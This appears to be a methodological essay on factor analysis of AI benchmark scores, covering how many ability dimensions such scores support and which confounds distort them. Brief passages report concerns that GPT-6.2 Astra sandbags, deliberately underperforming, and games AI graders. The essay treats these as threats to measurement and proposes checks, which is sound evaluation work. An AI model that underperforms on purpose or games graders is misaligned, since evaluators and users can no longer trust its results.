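ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra produced twelve scores, from six effort levels in two harnesses. Entering them as twelve test takers would make the table longer without adding another model. Public leaderboards have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are tuned versions, merges or compressed copies of a few base models, which they call "pseudo-replication".

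A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the damage. If n models come from base models with m versions each, and the scores of two versions of one base model correlate at ρ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 4,000 models come from 100 base models, with 40 versions of each and a ρ of 0.8. The effective sample size is about 124, so the typical chance error in a correlation near zero, which is about 1/√n, rises from 0.016 to about 0.09. The formula for effective sample size applies strictly to averages, and the loss is usually somewhat smaller for correlations, but 4,000 near-copies still provide far less information than 4,000 independent models would.

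Copies also affect what the analysis finds. If one popular base model has 600 tuned versions, much of the variation in the table comes from how people tuned that model, and the factors will partly describe tuning habits. Taking one version per base model avoids this but discards data. The analyst can instead keep all the versions and give each base model the same total weight. To estimate errors, the analyst can resample whole groups of related models instead of individual ones. Hardy and colleagues allow for differences between the contributors who submitted models. This accounts for similar uploads from one contributor, but not for related results from different contributors who tuned the same base model.

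### Old and new models in one table

In a mixed group of seven-year-olds and adults, vocabulary correlates strongly with grip strength because the adults are better at both. Among adults alone, the correlation is probably small. Mixing old and new AI models in one table likewise inflates the correlations between tasks, because the new models are generally better.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Take two equally large groups of models, an old one and a new one. Within each group, two tests both have a variance of 1 and correlate at r_w. The new group's average is d standard deviations higher on both tests. In the combined sample, each group's average is d/2 away from the overall average, which adds (d/2)², or d²/4, to the variance of each test. It adds the same amount to the covariance between the tests, because the new group is higher on both. Both tests have the same variance,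 so their correlation is the covariance divided by that variance:

r = (r_w + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

With r_w = 0.2 and d = 3, this is 2.45 / 3.25, or 0.75. Some other values are:

| Gap between the groups (d) | r_w = −0.3 | r_w = 0 | r_w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

If model generations differ enough in overall performance, analysing them together will make two tests appear to measure the same ability, even if models that score higher on one test score lower on the other within each generation.

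Combining model generations can hide most of the structure in a table. In the earlier four-task example, the sum of all four scores accounted for 53% of the total variance and the contrast between the pairs for 33%. If the sample combines two generations that are three standard deviations apart on every task, the correlation within each pair rises from 0.7 to 0.91, and the correlation between tasks in different pairs rises from 0.2 to 0.75. The sum then accounts for 85% of the variance and the contrast for only 10%, even though the tasks and the differences between models of the same generation are unchanged.

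Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding. It interprets this as evidence of a common factor. But it warns that benchmarks with few results spread over many years will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. This helps explain some high correlations for FrontierMath and METR's Time Horizons, on which current models differ.

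In the table above, two unrelated tests have a correlation of 0.69 when the generations are three standard deviations apart. That is close to Epoch AI's median correlation between categories, so a correlation of 0.68 is weak evidence that maths and coding draw on a common ability. Epoch AI's correlations aren't necessarily spurious, since the real gaps between generations are unknown and probably vary between pairs of benchmarks. Some of the correlations may also be imprecise, because Epoch AI included pairs with as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

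An analyst can recover r_w by subtracting each generation's average before calculating the correlations. But if developers really did improve a broad ability between generations, the subtraction removes that improvement too. I'd want to see both versions, since a factor that appears only in the pooled data may mostly reflect release dates. Narrowing the sample to the latest models can also remove a factor, as in the earlier grammar example.

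### Which tasks go into the table

A benchmark no longer separates the leading models once they all have nearly perfect scores. In ARC Prize's list, five models from October and November 2026 have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their scores have no variance, so the correlation with any other test is undefined for those five models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, where models must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. An analysis of the best models could miss a maths or hacking factor for this reason alone.

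ARC-AGI-3 has a different problem, which is that its scores fall into two distant groups. Of the 13 entries in the same list dated between 7 October and 20 November 2026, nine have an ARC-AGI-3 score. Four of these scores are above 97% and five are below 6%. The gap between the groups accounts for 99.9% of the variance, so the score is almost binary. Its correlation with ARC-AGI-2 across the nine models is 0.88, which shows little more than that the four strong models are better at both. The harness matters here too, since Gemini 4 Argon's standard score of 49.8% would put it in the middle of the gap.

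The other four entries have no ARC-AGI-3 score. Gaps like these are rarely random, because developers choose which results to publish. Mowshowitz writes that the benchmark graphs OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 are, as usual, "somewhat selected", and that some include only OpenAI's models. If the analyst keeps only models with complete scores, the sample may shrink to models from a few well-funded developers.

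Calculating each correlation from whichever models have both scores can produce a set of correlations that no single group of models could have, because each correlation may describe a different group. If test A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C in one group, B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more in that group. When the three correlations come from different groups, the third can fall below this minimum, and some factor-analysis methods then fail. Filling a gap with a prediction from the model's other scores makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

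Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. It can raise scores without any change in ability, and if the same leaked material covers several benchmarks, it can produce a separate factor. One defence is to keep the items secret. ARC Prize reports the best scores only on its semi-private and private task sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Another is to write new items. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months because it worried that GPT-6 Astra's exposure to older ones might have affected the model's results.

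Overlapping benchmarks can also produce factors. BBH consists of 23 of the hardest tasks in BIG-bench, so a table with both would count those tasks twice and probably give them a factor of their own. Composite scores have the same effect. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index correlates strongly with nearly all of the benchmarks it combines, as Epoch AI says is expected. Fleishman's finger dexterity factor is open to the same objection because four of its scores came from one pegboard, although three other tests also loaded on it.

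Benchmark names are also an unreliable guide to what overlaps. Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled items between benchmarks and refitted their factor models. The more flexible models still fitted well, which suggests that much of what items have in common is not specific to the benchmark they came from.

No statistical method can find an ability that none of the tasks require. The six benchmarks in that study cover instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. None of them lets a model explore an unfamiliar environment, so an ability to learn by exploring could not appear as a factor, however much the models differed in it. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize plans to focus its next benchmark on inventing new ideas.

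Fleishman avoided some of these problems because he designed tasks to measure a suspected ability and then varied them, instead of using whatever tests were available. Benchmark designers more often choose tasks because they are difficult, useful or easy to grade. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Fleishman's approach, since its designers started from four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. But an overall score can't show whether a model that fails is bad at exploring or bad at planning. Measuring the four components separately would take several tasks for each, all demanding as little as possible of the other three.

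The ability to keep track of things that change during a long text is a good candidate for this treatment. A researcher could write stories of equal length in which people swap objects 5, 10 or 20 times, and other stories with 5 swaps but increasing amounts of filler. The same two variations would work for computer programs and amended contracts. If the ability exists, models that handle more swaps well should also handle more changes to variables in a program and more amendments to a contract, even after the researcher allows for how well they handle length. This is a much more precise test than comparing three existing benchmarks, which may not differ in the right way.

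### Whether the model was trying

An ability test is supposed to measure the best that the test taker can do. Psychologists ask people to try their hardest and usually assume that they do, but this assumption is less safe for AI models. Mowshowitz warns that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. If some models sandbag on one kind of task but not on others, the sandbagging could look like a separate ability in a factor analysis.

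A score can also overstate the ability it is meant to measure. Mowshowitz's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If several benchmarks use similar AI graders, this skill will raise all of those scores together. An analyst can check for both problems by running the same task under different descriptions and having people regrade some of the answers.

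### A reliability study of one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a real score table comes from sources like these, in a study published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They used generalizability theory, which splits the variance of scores among the features that might explain it. Each score belonged to one model on one of the six benchmarks. The features were the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, the model's architecture and its deployment type (for example, base model, chat model or merge).

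| Source | Share of variance | Share after allowing for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% | 46% |
| Contributor | 9% | 8% |
| Architecture | 4% | 6% |
| Deployment type | 2% | 1% |
| Combinations of these | 27% | 27% |
| Unexplained | 15% | 11% |

The benchmark share mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. These are harmless in a factor analysis, which standardises each column first. Hardy and colleagues emphasise that the contributor matters more than the architecture, which is true in both columns, but the difference is small once they allow for size. "Contributor" is also a loose category that covers differences in training data, methods and documentation, and they warn against reading it as the causal effect of a person or company.

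They also measured how consistently scores rise with model size. For raw benchmark scores, the reliability of the relationship was only 0.53, meaning the slope varied between contexts by nearly as much as its average value. For the general factor, the reliability was 0.97. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first measures consistency across contributors, architectures and other features of the leaderboard, while the second comes from a statistical model that already controls for some of these. Still, on this leaderboard, general ability rose with size much more reliably than scores on a particular benchmark did.

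Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average left the overall order mostly intact, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% did. The order at the very top can therefore change a lot with the scoring method. This doesn't prove that the leaderboard put the wrong models first, because an average of six benchmarks and a general factor are different quantities.

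Some pairs of items stayed correlated under all six factor structures that the researchers tried, which is the most worrying result for factor analysis. Items should be uncorrelated once the factors are accounted for, so something other than the estimated abilities was affecting these answers. The strongest of these correlations were between IFEval and MuSR items, possibly because tuning affects the two in opposite ways. All these results come from one snapshot of one leaderboard of openly available models, with labels of uncertain quality, so the percentages will probably differ elsewhere.

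### Checking a published score table

These questions are worth asking before taking any factors from a table seriously:

- Does every row give the model version, harness, tools and reasoning effort? If not, a gap of 30 points between two models may have nothing to do with the models.
- How many base models are there? An analysis of 500 entries from 12 base models should report its errors as if the sample were much closer to 12 than to 500.
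- What are the earliest and latest release dates, and do the main correlations survive within a single year or a narrow range of overall scores?
- What does a plot of each benchmark's scores look like? A pile-up near 0% or 100%, or two clumps with nothing between them, means that the correlations rest on very little.
- Who decided which scores are missing, and how did the analyst fill the gaps?
- Do any benchmarks share items, source material or a grader? Removing one of them and repeating the analysis will often show whether a factor depends on the overlap.
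- Could the models have seen the answers during training? Results on private or newly written items should have roughly the same pattern as the rest.
- Is there evidence that the models were trying, such as similar scores when the task's stated purpose changes?
- For each ability that the analyst hoped to find, are there at least three tasks that require it and differ in other ways?

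## Deciding how many dimensions the scores support

Even with a clean table of scores, the analyst has to choose how many factors to extract. Every extra factor improves the fit, if only by fitting noise, so the analyst can't just pick the number that fits best. Psychologists have developed several rules for when to stop adding factors, but the rules often disagree. Researchers who applied them to AI models have arrived at anywhere from one factor to eight.

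### The rules and how they fail

The simplest rule, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1960, is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. A factor below that level accounts for less variation than a single standardised task does. In the earlier four-task example, the eigenvalues were 2.1, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so the rule correctly gives two factors.

Now suppose the two abilities are more closely related. Tasks 1 and 2 still correlate at 0.7, as do tasks 3 and 4, but the correlation between tasks in different pairs rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

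| Component | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four tasks | 1 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 minus tasks 3 and 4 | 1 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Task 1 minus task 2 | 1 − 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Task 3 minus task 4 | 1 − 0.7 | 0.3 |

The rule now keeps one factor, although two abilities generated the data. Those abilities correlate at 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, which leaves about a quarter of the variance in each independent of the other. Testing more models wouldn't help, because the true second eigenvalue is 0.5. Adding tasks would help, because with m tasks for each ability and the same correlations, the second eigenvalue is 0.3 + 0.1m, so the rule keeps two factors once there are eight tasks for each ability.

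In large tables, the rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 tends to keep too many. If 60 models took 44 unrelated tests, chance correlations alone would push about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues above 1. Real benchmarks are strongly correlated, which leaves less variance for chance factors, so the rule usually keeps fewer spurious factors than that.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, accounts for chance by simulating many tables of unrelated random numbers, each the same size as the real one. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in the simulations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a strict version with 500 simulated tables. Each factor's eigenvalue must exceed the 95th percentile of the simulated eigenvalues of the same rank, and the analysis stops at the first factor that fails.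 In a table of 60 models and 44 tasks, an eighth factor would need an eigenvalue of about 1.9 to match the average random table.

On an ordinary correlation table, parallel analysis also misses the second ability in the four-task example. The second eigenvalue averages a little over 1 in random data, but it is only 0.5 in the example. The comparison is unfair because the random tables contain no factors, while a strong first factor accounts for most of the variance in the real table, leaving less for the second. Some versions therefore replace the 1s on the table's diagonal with estimates of each task's communality, which removes the task-specific variance. The example's second eigenvalue then drops to about 0.06, but the one from random data shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The second ability would pass with a few thousand independent models and usually fail with a hundred. In a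 huge sample, even a trivial factor will pass.

In the Hull method, the analyst fits one factor, then two, then three, and calculates how much each step improves the fit per extra parameter. The method selects the number of factors after which that improvement falls most sharply. If a second factor raises a fit index by 0.20 and a third raises it by only 0.02, the answer is probably two. This is a sensible way to find the large factors, but it only compares the candidates with each other, so it produces an answer even when they all fit badly.

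Fit indices should detect that. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factor model fits than a model in which all the tasks are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is perfect. Common standards are a CFI of at least 0.90 or 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06 or 0.08.

A one-factor model of the four tasks predicts a correlation of 0.63 for every pair, but the true correlations are 0.7 for some pairs and 0.6 for others. With unlimited data, the model's CFI would be 0.96, which is good, and its RMSEA would be 0.21, which is very poor. Both indices reflect the same small misfit, but RMSEA is so high because it divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom, and this model has only two. An analyst who reported only one index could therefore defend either keeping or rejecting the one-factor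 model.

Another option is to hide some of the scores, fit the factor model to the rest, and choose the number of factors that best predicts the hidden scores. For the four tasks, the best prediction of task 1 from the other three explains 56% of its variance with two factors and 53% with one. In a small sample, errors in estimating the extra loadings could easily outweigh this gain. It's also safer to hide whole families of AI models, because if a hidden model's near-copies stay in the data, a factor that describes only one family's quirks will look useful.

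### Three factors from 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. They believed it was the first analysis of this kind on language models. The models are from the GPT-3 generation, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers often cite it.

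The Hull method gave three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next word of ordinary text. They used a rotation that lets factors correlate, and the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.51. These are far below the 0.86 in the example above, so on this evidence the three abilities are fairly distinct.

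The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample, which is partly fair. With nearly as many tasks as models, the usual fit statistics look bad even when the factor model is correct. But that also means the fit can't support the choice of three factors. A second analysis with Bayesian methods, which work better with small samples, found nearly the same three factors and left only a law-school admission test unassigned. But it used the same 29 models, so it couldn't correct for anything unusual about them.

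Three companies account for 21 of the 29 models in the sample, with nine from OpenAI, eight from Cohere and four from AI21. In the published factor scores, two versions of OpenAI's text-davinci model score above 3 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scores much above 1. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. One small OpenAI model, text-ada-001, accounts for more than half of the variance in language modelling because its score of −4 is so far below the other models' scores. The factors could still be real abilities, but without these three models the analysis might well have produced a different result.

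### Eight factors from 60 models

Maimon and colleagues had about twice as many models and a wider range of tasks, from sentiment classification to contract law. They chose the number of factors with the eigenvalue rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. This gave eight:

- general language understanding
- entailment and bias
- long-document comprehension
- instruction following and generation
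- question answering in specialised domains
- social and ethical judgment
- precision and fidelity
- graduate-level reasoning

Some of these factors are better supported than others. Eight tasks load at 0.79 or higher on long-document comprehension, including three on answering questions about a passage and two on summarising news. The strongest loading on social and ethical judgment is only 0.38, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any task. The eigenvalue rule and the 85% threshold are lenient for a table of this size, and parallel analysis might not have retained a factor this weak.

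Maimon and colleagues tested whether their eight-factor structure was fragile by measuring the angle between each new solution and the original. An angle of 0° is a perfect match, and they count anything up to 25° as strong similarity. Removing one task at a time changed the angle by at most 2.4°. Removing a random 30% of the models moved no factor by more than 14°. With nine or ten factors, the original eight moved by at most 26°, and the extra factors were redundant. With six or seven, some factors merged or disappeared, and the angles rose to between 43° and 60°.

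The results after removing tasks and models are reassuring, although removing a random 30% of models will usually leave relatives of them in the sample. The results for six and seven factors are weaker evidence that the eight are separate abilities, because going from eight factors to six has to merge or drop some of them regardless. The tasks within a factor also correlated well with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, was 0.84), but Maimon and colleagues had picked those tasks for their high loadings, which made a high alpha likely.

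A harder test fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and used them to describe newer ones. The average squared error rose from 0.10 for the earlier models to between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Maimon and colleagues interpret this as movement within the existing structure. But if the newer models had only moved within that structure, the eight factors should have described them about as well as the earlier ones. The newer models may also have changed in ways that the eight factors don't cover.

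### One factor, in English and Danish

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found its single factor with parallel analysis. The ten benchmarks came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and covered science, mathematics, coding, instruction following, long documents and the use of software tools. The highest loading is 0.94, for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The lowest is 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, so the general factor does not explain 41% of the variance in that benchmark.

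A second factor had little chance of being accepted here. Ten benchmarks have a total variance of 10, and the first factor accounts for 7.5 of it. In ordinary parallel analysis of a table this size, a second factor would need an eigenvalue of about 1.3, roughly half of the remaining variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which applied the eigenvalue rule to 19 models and five benchmarks, no second component could have passed. The first accounted for 90% of the variance, so the other four shared only 0.5.

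Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, studied 83 models on eight Danish tasks, including answering citizenship tests, summarizing news and classifying the sentiment of angry tweets. Both the eigenvalue rule and parallel analysis gave one factor. They report that it explains 95% of the variance in performance, but also that the first principal component explains 75%. The first two factors have eigenvalues of 5.9 and 0.3, so the 95% is the first factor's share of the variance that the factors explain (5.9 out of 6.2). Its share of all the variance in the eight tasks is 74% (5.9 out of 8). The lower figure is the one to compare with other studies.

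Holm and colleagues then ran the same analysis on four other leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Tasks | Factors by the eigenvalue rule | Factors by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danoliterate | 83 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish only | 199 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

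The last row shows a tiny factor passing in a large sample. The second factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard accounts for only 3% of the explained variance. Many of the 2,859 models are also near-copies of one another, while the rows in parallel analysis's simulated tables are all independent. Parallel analysis therefore treats the sample as much more informative than it is, and sets the threshold for keeping a factor too low.

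If two tables of scores each show a single factor, it isn't necessarily the same one. Overall scores on the Danish benchmark correlated at only about 0.5 with scores on HELM Lite and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which shared 12 and 15 models with it. With so few models, the true correlations could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Still, the general factor in Danish may partly reflect how much Danish a model saw in training, which would hardly matter in English.

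### Compressing six benchmarks

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) looked for redundancy in six benchmarks. In *metabench*, they used the answers of more than 5,000 models to 28,632 items to find the most informative ones. Less than 3% of the items were enough to reconstruct each benchmark's score with an average error of 1.24 percentage points, and the total score with an error of 0.58 points. A single factor underlying the six estimated abilities had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score.

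Most of the compression could come from redundancy within each benchmark, so this result doesn't prove that the six benchmarks measure one thing. Someone can estimate a model's accuracy on thousands of school maths problems from a well-chosen hundred, even if maths ability is unrelated to any other ability.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed *metabench* data from 5,055 models on 858 items and used three factors: quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and resistance to common misconceptions. The choice of three was based on how stable and interpretable the results were across random splits of the data. The questions that best represent these factors come largely from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively, so the factors may reflect three abilities or just the format and question style of each benchmark.

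### Why the counts differ

The choice of tasks is part of the explanation. Under the formula 0.3 + 0.1m, a narrow ability needs several tasks to form a factor, and a study with six or eight tasks rarely has enough. Maimon and colleagues had several summarisation tasks, which could group together. The ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which the researchers had selected as standard measures of general capability, include no comparable group. The level of analysis also matters. The six benchmark scores from metabench give one factor, but hundreds of individual items can reveal differences that disappear when each benchmark becomes a single number.

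Including a wider range of models reduces the number of factors. Holm and colleagues included models ranging from one with 124 million parameters to GPT-4, and only some were tuned to follow instructions. Maimon and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, and their open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Pooling old and new models has the same effect. In the previous section's mixture of two generations, the eigenvalue rule would keep only one factor, although it keeps two within each generation.

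Rotation changes how many factors look important, though not how many the analyst has extracted. In the version of the example with correlations of 0.6, the unrotated solution has a general factor with loadings of 0.81 and a contrast factor with loadings of 0.22. The general factor accounts for 93% of the explained variance, and most people would describe the result as one dimension with a small correction. After varimax rotation, each task loads 0.73 on one factor and 0.41 on the other, and each factor accounts for exactly half of the explained variance. The eight factors of Maimon and colleagues are uncorrelated and rotated, so their data could contain a strong general factor that doesn't appear in the list, and to some extent could be described as having either one dimension or eight.

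The choice of stopping rule also changed the number of factors for two of the five leaderboards in the table above. Even under one rule, the number can vary with the scores analyzed. Parallel analysis gave one factor for the ten Artificial Analysis benchmarks, but Kearns used it on a different set of scores and kept five.

### One dimension with corrections, or several correlated abilities

These results may mean that AI models differ mainly in general capability and that their other differences are small. The first dimension accounts for 74% of the variance in the eight Danish tasks and 75% in the ten Artificial Analysis benchmarks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports 80% for 14 models on 950 metrics, compared with 9% when the data are randomly shuffled. These studies used different tasks and samples, so the similarity is impressive.

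In that last study, a one-dimensional description had a typical error of 0.082, while the median measurement error was only 0.027. Measurement error therefore doesn't explain most of what the single dimension missed, but the missed variation was spread over many small components and didn't form a clear second dimension. If this holds generally, a profile with ten named abilities would mostly repeat one number ten times, and the rest of the information would be about individual tasks.

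The other reading is that several abilities nearly always rise together, because developers improve models by adding data, parameters and training that help with everything. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) shows formally that the number of statistically significant eigenvalues is only a lower bound on the number of dimensions, and that n models can never reveal more than n − 1. Both points are correct, but they don't show that any hidden dimensions exist.

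In the study that found a single factor, ten models also took Raven's matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Their scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. This is what one would expect if the standard benchmarks resemble each other more than they resemble the full range of possible tasks. But with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the evidence is weak.

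Scores on a fixed set of tasks may not be enough to decide between the readings. The correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 follow exactly from either two abilities that correlate at 0.86 or one general ability, with loadings of 0.77, plus a small separate influence on each pair, with loadings of 0.32. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity with Fleishman's psychomotor abilities, where Chaiken and colleagues could barely distinguish four factors from one. But the readings imply different results for new models and tasks. If the abilities are separate, someone should be able to build a model that is strong in one and weak in another, or write new tasks on which scores for the two diverge.

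The first reading better summarizes scores on common benchmarks when the sample runs from weak models to strong ones. It's much less certain for similarly capable models, or for kinds of work the benchmarks don't cover.

### What "minimal" can mean

Fleishman's team wanted the fewest abilities that would serve their purpose, and that number depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to reproduce the correlations, the minimum is the smallest number of factors that a statistical test doesn't reject. This minimum partly reflects how much data the analyst has, because it tends to grow with the sample size. In the four-task example with correlations of 0.6, a standard test needs about 105 independent models to have an 80% chance of rejecting a single factor. An analyst with 30 models would usually conclude that one factor is enough, while an analyst with 1,000 would almost certainly conclude that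 it isn't.

Testing predictions gives a more useful minimum for the number of dimensions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported up to three factors. They also tested whether extra dimensions help predict a model's results on 112 tasks from which it had answered no items.

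Their method is a form of item response theory, which estimates the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + k₃θ₃ − δ)))

Here g is the model's general ability and the three θs are its levels on additional dimensions. The ks are the item's loadings on those dimensions, δ is its difficulty, and α measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Setting the ks to zero gives the one-dimensional version.

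After only 16 well-chosen items, the full version predicted accuracy on the unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. It did better than the one-dimensional version, and its advantage grew as the items came from more tasks. But when the researchers chose one fixed set of items for all models, the one-dimensional version did about as well until the set reached 32 items, presumably because so few answers are not enough to place a model on several scales at once. The difference was also much smaller for new items from tasks already sampled. Krumdick and colleagues found that two dimensions, or more than three, sometimes predicted better than three did. So even for prediction, the minimum number of dimensions depends on how many answers are available and how unfamiliar the new tasks are. The random splits may also have put related models on both sides, which would make the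 extra dimensions look slightly more useful than they are.

A decision may need even fewer dimensions. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores from Maimon and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences. A plain average of the task scores had a correlation of 0.86, and a single question-answering task, HotpotQA, had one of 0.97. HotpotQA had the highest correlation of 44 tasks, measured on only 13 models, so 0.97 is surely too high. Even so, a company that only wants to know which chatbot people will like might not need factors.

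Other decisions need more dimensions than the statistics alone would justify. In the four-task example, the second ability improves predictions by less than three percentage points, but about one model in 16 is a standard deviation better at one ability than at the other. If a company is choosing between two candidate models with the same general score, only the second ability can distinguish them. A regulator might care about a factor that affects only hacking tasks. In a table of 50 tasks, that factor might account for 2% of the variance, and every rule in this section could drop it with almost no loss of accuracy in the average prediction.

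## Checking what each dimension measures and predicts

After choosing the number of factors, the analyst names each one, usually by looking for what the tasks with the highest loadings have in common. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* names its first factor "quantitative reasoning" because the GSM8K questions that load on it most strongly are school maths problems with several steps of arithmetic. That's a reasonable guess, but GSM8K questions are also short stories with a single number as the answer, and developers often train models on similar questions. "Good at word problems" or "saw a lot of school maths in training" would fit the loadings equally well.

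A dimension's name is a hypothesis about a construct, the psychologists' term for something that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that a construct gets its meaning from its links to the tests that measure it and to the outcomes it should predict. An analyst can check those links. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, recommends that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, measure only that, and justify their claim to have done so.

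### Four checks on a name

If an analyst names a factor "reasoning", models that score high on it should also do well on reasoning tests that were not used in the analysis. Psychologists call this convergent validity. The factor should correlate less with tests of other things, such as trivia, which they call discriminant validity. Kearns gives the example of a maths benchmark whose scores correlate no more strongly with another maths benchmark than with a history quiz. In that case there is no reason to speak of a mathematical ability, because a general ability to do well on benchmarks would explain the scores just as well.

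Two tests can also correlate because they share a format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two abilities in at least two ways each, which separates the ability from the format. With invented numbers, the correlations might look like this:

| Pair of tests | If the factor is reasoning | If the factor is skill at multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and reasoning (written answers) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
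| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (multiple choice) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (written answers) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A single question can require several abilities too. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) discusses BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One BBQ question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires the model to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence. This may be why BBQ loaded on the factor that Burnell and colleagues named reasoning.

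Another check is to vary only how much reasoning a task takes, much as Fleishman did in 1957 when he rotated the display in a choice-reaction task. A researcher could write problems that take two, four or eight steps but have the same length, vocabulary and background facts. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the models solve 96% and 81% of the two-step problems, but 85% and 43% of the eight-step problems, so the gap grows from 15 points to 42. If the factor is reasoning, the gap between models with high and low factor scores should widen in roughly this way as the steps increase, and padding the problems with irrelevant sentences should affect the gap much less.

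The fourth check is to predict scores on new tasks. The analyst should say beforehand which tasks need reasoning and which don't, then compare the factor's predictions with those from simpler predictors, such as model size or the average benchmark score. ADeLe, a set of rating scales for what each test question demands, was designed partly to make such predictions. A factor that predicts no better than the average score may still be real, but it doesn't improve the forecast.

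Kearns also suggests altering the circuits inside an AI model that researchers have linked to a capability, an option Fleishman never had. If disabling a "reasoning" circuit lowered scores on every reasoning task but didn't change trivia scores, that would be much stronger evidence than any correlation.

### A general factor in 591 models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) named the factors before looking for them. They took four abilities from a theory of human cognition that builds on Carroll's hierarchy: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They assigned tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard to these abilities based on the task descriptions. Most of the tasks came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on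 academic subjects. According to Kearns, the leaderboard listed 3,862 models in March 2024, and Ilić and Gignac cut these to 591 by using clustering and judgement to remove redundant ones.

No model that divided the tasks among the four abilities fit acceptably. The model that did fit had a general factor behind every test and one narrower factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. Its CFI was 0.984 and its RMSEA was 0.089. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and that factor explained 65.6% of the variance. The four abilities, whose names come from human psychology, therefore failed the discriminant check. However, most of the tasks came from one multiple-choice collection, which would make separate abilities hard to detect even if they exist.

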